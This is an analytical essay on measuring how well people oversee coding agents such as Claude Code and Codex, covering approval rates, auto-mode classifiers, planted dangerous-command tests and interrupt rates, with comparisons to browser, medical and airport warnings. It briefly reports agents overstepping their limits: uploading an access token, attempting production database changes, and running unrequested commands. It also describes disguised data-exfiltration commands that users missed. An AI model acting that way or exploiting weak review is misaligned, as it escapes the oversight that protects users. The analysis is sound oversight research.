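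In 12 of the scenarios, the agent proposed an action that the user had not requested. In 8 of those, the majority still thought the agent should go ahead. So an action can exceed the user's instructions without being one the user should refuse. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, 36.6% of the overstepping runs came from tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm. An analyst who counts every unauthorised action as bad will get a much higher base rate of bad actions, and a much lower ceiling on the catch rate, than one who counts only harmful actions.

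### Why people reject plans

The gap between 39% and 3% shows that users don't approve everything they see, but it doesn't show that they neglect permission prompts, because people have more reasons to reject a plan than a permission prompt. A developer may prefer another library, want the tests written first or remember a requirement they forgot to mention. None of these makes the plan dangerous, and the developer may reject it just to ask for changes.

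A plan also combines many choices. If a plan contains 16 independent choices and a developer has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the chance that they object to at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. Real choices aren't independent, and nobody has counted how many a typical plan contains, but the example shows that developers could produce both of Anthropic's figures while scrutinizing each choice equally.

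A rejection need not mean the agent made a mistake. In a study described by Daniel Vaughan (2026), Peralta and colleagues examined 9,799 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that agents had written and people had reviewed. After inspecting 717 of them by hand, they concluded that rejections substantially overstate agent error.

A fairer test of Anthropic's argument would compare the same people's responses to plans and prompts with similar stakes, and record why they refused. If users rejected a plan because it included deleting a database, but approved the same deletion in a prompt, that would be evidence of inattention.

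### Browser warnings and medication alerts

Researchers faced the same problem with browser security warnings more than a decade ago. Many security experts believed that users ignored the warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used Chrome and Firefox telemetry to see how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in ordinary browsing.

The base rate for warnings about malware and phishing sites was known to be close to 100%, because false alarms were so rare that users should have turned back almost every time. When the base rate is 100%, the second half of the identity is zero and the refusal rate equals the catch rate. Users clicked through between 7.2% and 23.2% of these warnings, depending on the browser and the threat, so they heeded roughly 77% to 93% of them, contrary to the belief that people ignore all warnings.

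The click-through rate was harder to interpret for SSL warnings, which appear when a browser can't verify a website's identity. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of them. Either a real attack or a badly configured server can trigger one, and Akhawe and Felt could not tell how often people were ignoring valid warnings and how often they were dismissing false alarms. They note that someone who clicks through may not have read the warning, or may have decided that it was mistaken.

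They therefore looked for other signs of attention. Chrome users clicked through 81.8% of warnings about an untrusted issuer but only 57.4% of warnings about an expired certificate, which suggests that at least some people noticed the difference. But 47% of those who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who turned back took up to 3.5 seconds. People also clicked through the more common errors faster, as one would expect if they were tired of seeing them.

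An agent company could look for the same patterns by comparing approval rates and waiting times across kinds of action. It should not expect rates similar to those for browser warnings, because a browser shows a warning when something looks wrong, while Claude Code asks about whole classes of actions, most of them harmless.

Hospital software warns doctors when a medication order may be unsafe, and doctors override most of these alerts. Unlike a software company, a hospital can use patients' records to judge whether an override was right. Park, Chae and colleagues did this for 382 alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital (*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, 2022). Doctors had overridden 92.9% of them, almost the same as the share of prompts that Claude Code users approved in Anthropic's earlier figure.

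| | Alert was relevant | Alert was not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor heeded it | 13 | 14 |
| Doctor overrode it | 15 | 340 |

The doctors were right to override most of the alerts, although the override rate looks careless. Only 28 of the alerts were relevant to the patient, and the reviewers judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. Yet the doctors heeded only 13 of those 28 alerts, a catch rate of 46%. The refusal rate and base rate alone would have allowed a catch rate of up to 96%, so that ceiling would not have revealed the problem.

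These percentages don't describe the hospital's alerts in general, because Park and colleagues chose medications whose alerts doctors often overrode, and sampled overridden and heeded cases separately. The reviewers' initial agreement on whether a doctor had responded appropriately was only fair. The catch rate is also a rough estimate because it is based on just 28 relevant alerts.

The study's sample also included 182 alerts logged as heeded because the doctor had changed or dropped the order. In at least 155 of these cases, the doctor ordered the same medication again within 48 hours. An agent's log could mislead in the same way if a developer refuses a command at the prompt and then runs it by hand in another window.

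Doctors can override two kinds of alert at similar rates even when most overrides of one kind are appropriate and most of the other are not. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In one of them, by Nanji and colleagues, doctors overrode 77.4% of alerts about drug allergies and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides.

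### Approving first and checking later

Approving a prompt unread can be reasonable if the user can easily undo the action. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read a prompt properly and one prompted action in a hundred is bad. A developer who reads every prompt spends about 17 minutes for each bad action they find. That is worthwhile if the action would have deleted a production database, but it takes more time than it saves if the developer could have undone the action in two minutes.

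Anthropic applies similar reasoning in auto mode. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without the classifier checking the edits, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the files. Version control doesn't protect against everything an agent does. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, one agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster, and another attempted changes to a production database.

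In its February study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, according to the software company Cosmic. If the same share of permission prompts were for irreversible actions, someone who approved 250 prompts a day without reading them would let through two such actions, though they might have wanted both. The share among prompts may be higher, because agents often don't need permission for harmless actions such as reading a file.

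Whether users take more care with actions they can't undo may be a better sign of calibrated trust than their overall approval rate. *DelegationBench* gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable, but permanently deleting it is harder to justify. A developer who instantly approves reversible actions and pauses over irreversible ones may be using their attention well, even with an approval rate of 97%.

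Users may also postpone their review. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 programmers using GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as they typed. After a short coding task, the programmers watched recordings of their work and labelled what they had been doing at each moment. One label, "deferring thought", meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to check it later.

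Programmers accepted 98% of the suggestions they saw when they deferred checking, compared with 34% overall. The 98% largely follows from how deferral is defined, so what they did next is more informative. In 53% of these cases, they checked the code immediately after accepting it. They later edited 53% of the accepted suggestions they had deferred checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that deferred checking inflates acceptance rates.

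The time people wait before accepting a suggestion is a poor measure of attention, because they check some suggestions after accepting them. In one study, the average checking time for these deferred suggestions was 3.25 seconds when the researchers counted only the time before acceptance, and 15.21 seconds when they included the checking that followed.

Programmers sometimes had good reason to accept Copilot's suggestions before reviewing them. Copilot could suggest code one line at a time, and a line might call a function that Copilot had not yet written, so it made sense to accept several lines and judge them together. An agent's edits can depend on each other in the same way. The study was small and used short, assigned tasks, so its percentages may not carry over to agents, but it shows that people can accept code first and review it afterward.

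This defence works much better for edits than for commands. A developer can accept an edit and read it a minute later with little risk, but a command that sends data to an outside server takes effect at once. A combined approval rate therefore mixes approvals that users can still reconsider with approvals that they can't. Separate rates would be more useful, and a very high rate would be more worrying for irreversible commands than for edits.

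### The prompts that no longer appear

An approval rate covers only the actions that still trigger a prompt, and users have been removing prompts. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow commands that start an interpreter such as Python or Node. The two permissions are almost equivalent in practice, because an interpreter can run whatever code the agent gives it. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those with rules.

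Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode, which turns permission prompts off, or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Users allow every action in this mode, but none of these actions count towards the approval rate.

Removing prompts can move the approval rate in either direction. Suppose a developer answers 100 prompts. Eighty are for the same test command, which they always approve, and they refuse 3 of the other 20, so their approval rate is 97%. They then save a rule that allows the test command automatically. When they next do the same work, they see only 20 prompts and refuse 3, so their approval rate is 85%, although their judgement hasn't changed.

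Suppose all 3 of a developer's refusals concern Python scripts, and the developer gets tired of the prompts and allows every Python command. Their approval rate on the remaining prompts rises to 100%, and the actions they used to refuse now run without a prompt. A company that watched only the approval rate would wrongly infer that trust had declined in the first case, and could mistake the loss of oversight in the second for growing satisfaction with the agent.

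Akhawe and Felt described the same effect in browsers. Firefox remembered a user's decision to ignore an SSL warning for a particular site, while Chrome asked every time. They imagined someone who turns back at one site's warning but visits a second site nine times despite its warning. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and clicks through one, a rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same person sees ten warnings and clicks through nine, a rate of 90%.

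Saved rules may be better evidence of trust than the remaining approval clicks. A rule that allows only a code formatter suits a developer who has learned that one task is safe. A rule that allows every Python command covers both a harmless calculation and a script that deletes files. The narrow rule shows what Lee and See call functional specificity, which the broad one lacks. An analyst who can see the settings could track how broad people's rules are, but Anthropic notes that many users create broad rules for convenience, so breadth isn't a pure measure of trust.

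The denominator of the approval rate also shifts in OpenAI's Codex. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. OpenAI says sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with the automated reviewer on than in manual mode. The reviewer's own approval rate is 99.1% for actions that need approval to leave the sandbox, but OpenAI gives 99.93% for all actions, including those that stay inside it.

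An approval rate is easier to interpret if the company also publishes the share of all the agent's actions that users were asked to approve. In the earlier made-up session with a 90% approval rate, for example, the user decided only 5% of the actions. If the approval rate stays at 97% while that share falls from 40% to 5%, users are overseeing much less of the agent's work.

Auto mode changes both how many approval prompts users see and what those prompts are about. Anthropic says that when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Many of the remaining prompts therefore concern actions that the classifier has already judged risky. Auto mode is now the default for many users, so a future approval rate of 97% would mean something quite different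 from the one Anthropic published in August.

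## Testing attention with planted dangerous commands

By planting a dangerous command it wrote itself, a company can measure the catch rate, which it can't get from an approval log. Every approval of that command is a mistake, so the catch rate is the share of people who refuse it, and the company doesn't have to estimate the base rate.

Anthropic reported such a test when it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

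The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, a catch rate of 13.6%. The usual 95% interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), is about 12% to 16%. It accounts for chance in who took part but not for the choice of commands. Anthropic published neither the commands nor how many different ones it used, and testers might do much better or worse on other commands.

Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands and published the totals and the cases where the classifier and the tester disagreed. Readers can calculate the remaining figures by subtraction.

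| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have raised that only to 89.6%. The testers were also worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed, refusing 6 of those 116 (5.2%) compared with 14.6% of the commands it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

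Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would explain the drop, but so might differences between testers. If the dangerous prompt appeared after a set time, the people who had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt or how many testers were in each group.

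### How far the result carries

Some features of the study probably made testers less careful than real users. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so a destructive command threatened nothing they owned. Research on visual search suggests that incentives affect how well people find a target among other items. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal, though a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

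Other features probably made testers more careful. They knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while a real threat may look routine. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which video-recording people during a search improved detection overall. Nobody knows which set of influences was stronger, but testers would have to be far less careful than real developers for manual review to be reliable. Even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about six in ten.

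It is also unclear how closely the testers resembled Claude Code's users. They are described as professional testers in Anthropic's text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the separate claim that auto mode stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

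Anthropic used the study to argue that its classifier should replace the prompts, and a clearly dangerous command is the kind of action the classifier is designed to block. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation of auto mode, used deliberately ambiguous tasks. It found a significantly higher miss rate than the 17% Anthropic had reported for real traffic, particularly because the classifier didn't monitor file edits. The 89% is therefore not a reliable measure of how well the classifier handles less obvious dangers.

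The most important missing figure is the testers' false-refusal rate. Without it, nobody can calculate their discrimination, which psychologists often measure with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-refusal rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. A d′ of 0 means someone refuses good and bad actions equally often. The testers' d′ could have been low or fairly high, depending on how many harmless commands they refused.

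| Harmless commands refused | d′ at a catch rate of 13.6% |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | 0 |
| 3%, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users refuse | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 |

In the last row, the testers can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones fairly well but rarely refuse either. The testers also answered ordinary prompts in the same sessions, so Anthropic could calculate the missing rate without another experiment if the vendor kept those answers.

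### A game full of threats

People caught far more threats in a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026). Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Wauters analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs, and about 34% of the commands were threats. Mean accuracy was 66.3%, which Wauters treats as missing one threat in three.

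The miss rates for particular kinds of threat fit Wauters's interpretation of that figure. They ranged from 11.7% for obviously destructive commands to 35.0% for commands that went beyond the agent's proper scope, such as reading a file of passwords. If the figure covered harmless commands as well, it would be unimpressive, because a player who approved everything would be right about 66% of the time.

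Some players who caught every threat in the game also blocked many safe commands. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Players blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time.

Miss rates varied widely between threats. Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project. The agent's history, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside server, but 64.7% of players approved it. Players missed the three threats disguised in this way 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that stole data or ran hostile code. A company could therefore get a high or low catch rate from the same users by planting different commands.

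Whether a planted command is dangerous can depend on the user. Players split almost evenly over a command that displays a settings file called `.zshrc`. Some developers keep passwords in that file, so the command could be dangerous for them but harmless for others.

The gap between the game and Anthropic's study doesn't isolate the effect of rarity. Players knew they were looking for threats and lost points for mistakes, while Anthropic's testers thought they were doing a coding study. The threats were also different. Wauters points out that threats are rare in everyday work. Laboratory experiments have tested the effect of rarity alone.

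### Why people miss rare threats

In a typical experiment, people look for a T among Ls, or for a weapon in an X-ray image, and report whether it is there. They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches where 40% to 60% of trials had a target with searches where 1% to 30% did. Rarity had no reliable effect on d′, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets (a standardised difference of 0.13), but it had a large effect (1.80) on their criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they report a target. The true shift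 in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Expertise made no reliable difference, so radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect too.

A stricter criterion for refusing can lower the catch rate even if discrimination stays the same. Someone with a d′ of 2 and no bias toward approving or refusing catches 84% of bad actions and refuses 16% of good ones. If they become much more reluctant to refuse, they might catch 31% of bad actions and refuse 0.6% of good ones, with the same d′ of 2.

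That reluctance can be sensible when bad actions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for bad actions. Someone using the stricter criterion approves about 5 more of the bad actions but refuses about 151 fewer good ones. The stricter criterion is better unless approving one bad action does more harm than refusing about 28 good ones.

Researchers have also studied how people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people look at fewer objects and answer "absent" sooner when targets are rare. Pressing the same button repeatedly can also become a habit. A developer who stops reading a long command halfway, or clicks "Yes" without reading it, may be making similar mistakes.

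The comparison with permission prompts has limits, partly because a prompt presents one command to judge, while a search display contains many objects. Caruso and colleagues also found that the shift in criterion was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. In some experiments where people classified single items without such feedback, making targets rarer had the opposite effect, and people began to count more things as targets. Users of an agent get partial feedback. When they approve a command and nothing goes wrong, they learn that it was probably harmless, but when they refuse one, they rarely find out whether they were right.

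### Planted threats in airport scans

Many airports use threat image projection systems, which insert a prerecorded X-ray image of an item such as a gun or a bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag during normal screening. When a screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners overall caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted images. Planted tests can therefore help compare people or track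 changes over time, but they may overstate how many real threats people would catch.

The tests also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners could learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons. A planted command could have the same problem if it was unrelated to what the agent had just said it was doing.

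Even this large dataset had no false-alarm rate, because the system counted only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners rejected many of them for valid reasons such as oversized bottles of liquid. A count of refused agent commands would likewise combine false alarms with valid refusals.

A reliable score for one person takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, as opposed to chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication, as long as the images weren't too easy. They recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, which took 214 images on average. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes k times longer:

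New reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original test. If a 100-image test has a reliability of 0.7, a one-image test has a reliability of about 0.02. Anthropic tested each person once, which is enough to estimate the average for a large group but provides almost no information about any one tester. The result would look the same whether every tester had a 13.6% chance of catching the command or 13.6% of testers always caught such commands and the rest never did. If dangerous commands were planted at this airport's target rate for threats, 2.9% of scans, an agent user would have to answer about 3,400 prompts to complete 100 tests.

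### Behaviour that goes with missed errors

Results from planted tests accumulate slowly, so a company might look for everyday behaviour that predicts who would fail them. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour in 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival items for a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers, such as a wrong admission price.

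For the article and the trip, Liu and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final work. For the quiz, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Software then grouped similar stretches of behaviour, and the researchers looked for groups with unusually high or low overreliance.

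| Task | More overreliance | Less overreliance | Could an agent product log it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted whole paragraphs 5 or 6 times a minute without editing | Pasted 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text | Copying from its own window, but not edits in other programs |
| Article and trip | No distinctive pattern | Read the task closely at the start | Only if the task is inside the product |
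| Quiz | Returned to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items alone | Partly, from switches between windows |
| Article | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Made small, precise edits | Only if the user edits inside the product |
| Quiz | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No distinctive pattern | The messages, but not the reason for the pause |

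These people hesitated and asked questions but still accepted the wrong answer, so a long pause at a permission prompt may not be a sign of care. The experiment may have encouraged this, because the researchers had told the chatbot to defend its errors. If it had admitted its mistakes when challenged, the same doubts might have led people to the right answer.

Some of these signs would be of little use for a coding agent, because the agent edits files itself and a careless user has nothing to copy and paste. The closest equivalents would be how long the user looked at a change, whether they opened it in full and whether they edited it later. A product built into a code editor could record much more of this than one that runs in a terminal, but recording every scroll and keystroke would be far more intrusive than recording approvals.

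The evidence isn't strong enough to label individual users either. Each pattern appeared in only one or two of the tasks, and the pause pattern came from nine people. Liu and colleagues say they had too little data to build a predictive model. They add that a 15-minute limit, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour in someone who didn't overtrust the chatbot. A company would need planted tests to find out whether similar signs predict missed commands among its own users.

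### Planting tests in a live product

Planted tests can change the behaviour they measure. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare targets and mixed in extra trials that always contained one. The extra trials helped people find real targets, apparently by making targets seem more common. But when all the extra trials contained one kind of target, people got no better at finding the other kind. If a company planted only commands that steal passwords, its users might become more alert to theft but no better at noticing a command that deletes files. The measured catch rate would then overstate how well they notice dangerous commands in general.

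The tests could also do harm. Airport screeners know they are being tested, and finding threats is their job, but a developer using an agent is a customer who expects the prompt to describe the real action. A developer who sees a fake command that appears to steal passwords might shut down their computer and call their security team. If the fake text replaces the description of a genuine action, as in Anthropic's study, refusing it could stop legitimate work. The product would have to explain the test immediately and show the original prompt again.

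Users who know about the tests may also dismiss a real attack as another test. Buser and colleagues describe a similar danger at airports, where a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no planted threat.

The EU's aviation security rules (EUR-Lex, 2023) offer a partial model. They forbid any hint that a planted image is coming and require a message afterwards, whether the screener caught or missed it. Only authorised people may manage the system, and a public authority must check that the images are realistic. An agent company could adopt similar rules and ask for users' general consent in advance, without saying when a test would come. People who agreed might be more careful than those who declined, so the company would have to accept some bias in its results.

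The EU rules also require systems to record each screener's results, which would be harder to justify for users of an agent. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, and employers might want to do the same with developers. Punishing a developer for missing one planted command would be close to arbitrary, because a single test reveals so little. Publishing only group averages would avoid this and still provide a catch rate.

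### What a low catch rate shows

A low catch rate is direct evidence that people check poorly at the prompt, but it doesn't show why. A tester may have approved the dangerous command because they trusted the agent, were tired of prompts, or assumed that the study's organisers wouldn't let anything go wrong. A developer may check less carefully because they rely on backups, a sandbox or a colleague's later review.

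Fatigue probably doesn't fully explain why testers in Anthropic's study missed dangerous commands. They caught only about 17% of them early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. The later fall to 5% could reflect fatigue, but it could also reflect a growing belief that the agent's commands were harmless, which is closer to trust.

Further tests could help separate these causes. If fatigue is responsible, people should catch more of the planted commands after a break or when the product shows them fewer prompts. If people are relying on later safeguards, they should catch more when they know no later safeguards exist. To test for overtrust, researchers could ask people how often they expect the agent to propose a dangerous command and compare the answers with how often it does.

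## What interruptions reveal

A user who approves a bad command without reading it can still stop the agent while the command is running. Under auto-approve, where the agent acts without asking first, stopping it is the main way to intervene before a turn ends. The interrupt rate, the share of turns that users stop early, might therefore show whether people who no longer check each action are still paying attention.

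In its February 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that new users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. The experienced users also auto-approved more often, which on its own would suggest they supervised the agent less.

Anthropic argues that the two trends together show a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong, and they may have developed better instincts for when to do so. Anthropic takes this as a sign of "some form of active monitoring" and expects the interrupt rate to level off as users settle into a stable style.

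Anthropic offers two other explanations in a footnote. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Manual approval was the default, which steered new users towards approving actions. Anthropic adds that supervising by interruption works unusually well for software, because people can test and compare code before they release it.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more sceptical, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" than new ones and let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. The interruption rate rises by only 4 percentage points with experience, but that is an 80% increase.

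Whether users interrupt often enough depends on how many turns were going wrong, which neither way of putting it shows. As with permission prompts, the share of turns users interrupt limits the share of bad turns they could have caught. If 20% of turns were going wrong, users who interrupted 9% of turns stopped at most 45% of the bad ones midway. If only 5% were going wrong, they could have stopped them all.

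### Why users stop the agent

Anthropic had Claude infer the reasons for 500,000 interruptions from the surrounding session and group similar reasons together.

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions | Was the agent at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Often |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% | No |
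| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% | No |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |

In at least 19% of interruptions, the user had enough help, wanted to take over or had changed the requirements, none of which suggests distrust. For example, a developer who asks why a test is failing may spot the cause in the agent's first few lines of output and stop it to make the fix. An analyst would be wrong to count that as distrust, because the agent had already helped the developer find the cause.

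The 32% for missing context or corrections includes both agent mistakes and details that users left out. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a study of publicly shared coding agent sessions, describes a case where the agent was clearly at fault. A user asked it to update a README file, but it began running installation commands, so the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In other cases, a user may interrupt to add a requirement they forgot, even though the agent correctly followed the instructions it had. Complaints about slowness are also ambiguous, since a developer can find an agent slow and still trust its output.

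The listed reasons add up to 68%, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive. Claude's labels may also be wrong, especially when a user stopped the agent without explaining why.

The published data combine the reasons for interrupting across all experience levels, so they don't show why interruptions rise with experience from 5% of turns to 9%. If corrections make up 32% of interruptions at every level, they rise from 1.6% of turns to 2.9%. But if the whole increase comes from people interrupting because they already had enough help, corrections stay at 1.6% of turns, and the rise isn't evidence of closer monitoring.

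### A rise without closer monitoring

The interrupt rate can also rise just because more turns run under auto-approve. Suppose that all users, new and experienced, interrupt 4% of turns when they approve actions step by step and 15% of turns under auto-approve. If 20% of turns run under auto-approve, the overall interrupt rate is:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 15% = 6.2%

If the share under auto-approve grows to 40%, it becomes:

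0.6 × 4% + 0.4 × 15% = 8.4%

The total rises by 2.2 percentage points, though nobody has changed how they monitor the agent within either mode. Moving to auto-approve is still a change in how people supervise, and it is part of Anthropic's argument. But the rise in this example is not evidence that experienced users watch more closely or have better instincts.

The change of mode could explain the whole rise from 5% to 9% only if interrupt rates differed more between the modes. If auto-approve went from 20% to 40% of turns, users would have to interrupt 1% of turns when approving step by step and 21% under auto-approve. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the interrupt rate for each mode at each level of experience.

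The interrupt rate can rise while oversight falls, because some interruptions replace refusals. Suppose a turn contains 10 permission prompts and the user has an independent 3% chance of refusing each one. The user then refuses at least one action in about 26% of turns. With the 4% chance of an interruption included, the user intervenes in about 29% of turns. Under auto-approve there are no prompts to refuse, so the same user can intervene only by interrupting, which they do in 15% of turns. Their interrupt rate has almost quadrupled, but the share of turns in which they intervene has roughly halved.

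Refusals and interruptions are also hard to tell apart in real logs. Baumann and colleagues found that in 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although presenting plans made up only 0.1% of all its tool calls. Interrupting at that point, before any code changed, is closer to rejecting a plan than to catching a running agent in a mistake.

Now that auto mode is the default, many of Anthropic's new users no longer start by approving each action, which makes it possible to test how much the default matters. If these users interrupt about as often as experienced ones did, the old default probably explains much of the gap. If they still interrupt about 5% of turns, experience looks more important. The comparison would be imperfect because auto mode's classifier blocks some actions, leaving users less to interrupt.

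### Harder tasks and longer turns

Users interrupt more on complex tasks. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) reports that users interrupted 7.1% of turns on the most complex goals in Anthropic's data. Harder tasks probably don't explain the whole rise, because if experience made no difference at a given level of complexity, even users who attempted only the most complex goals would interrupt about 7.1% of turns, not 9%.

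That argument depends on the accuracy of the complexity ratings, which Claude assigned. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks within the top category, and the two figures come from different samples. Users also have less need to interrupt an agent that has already stopped to ask for clarification, which Claude Code did in 16.4% of turns on the most complex goals. A new model that asked more questions could lower the interrupt rate without any change in trust.

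Turn length affects the interrupt rate more directly. A user has more time to interrupt a long turn than a short one, and more time to become impatient. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting in each minute the agent works, they will interrupt 5% of one-minute turns but 9.75% (1 − 0.95²) of two-minute turns. The interrupt rate nearly doubles, though the user is no more likely to interrupt in any given minute.

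A rate per minute corrects for this:

Interruptions per minute = number of interruptions ÷ total minutes of agent work

The total should include both the minutes before an interruption and the minutes in turns that ended normally. In the example, the user has the same chance of interrupting in each minute, however long the turns are. If experienced users interrupted more often per minute than new ones, longer turns could not explain the difference.

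Public logs fit the idea that longer turns attract more interruptions. Baumann and colleagues compared requests to write code with requests to explain or test it. The writing requests led to turns 1.8 times as long on average, and users interrupted those turns more often. But people may also care more about changes to their code than about explanations of it, so length may not be the only cause.

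The number of interruptions per minute also depends on how long the agent spends waiting. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code telemetry from companies, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Waits like this lower the rate per minute even if the user is just as vigilant. A rate per action would avoid this problem, although a single action can be anything from reading a file to rewriting one. Jellyfish Research also could not tell whether a user had interrupted a run or given the agent more context, so a company with similar data could not calculate either rate reliably.

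### Watching without interrupting

Even a rate per minute doesn't show whether the user was watching. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about what they do while an agent runs. Ten said they often watch it to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had noticed an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. This is direct evidence that some users monitor agents the way Anthropic describes.

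Interviews with 12 people also suggest that monitoring an agent is difficult. Most found the agent's running account of its work hard to follow. One said they often failed to notice that the agent had finished, even when they were watching for it. Another, who could not judge what the agent was doing, said "I basically trust it." Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media.

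In an interrupt log, an uninterrupted turn looks the same whether the user followed every step and found nothing wrong or spent the time on their phone. Pu and colleagues interviewed too few people to estimate how common each behavior is. But their interviews suggest that the same person may do both on the same day, so a single interrupt rate may not describe even one user's habits well.

### Fewer interventions among Anthropic's staff

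Anthropic found the opposite trend among its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, the agent's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic interpreted this favourably too, saying that people were giving the agent more autonomy and getting better results while needing to intervene less.

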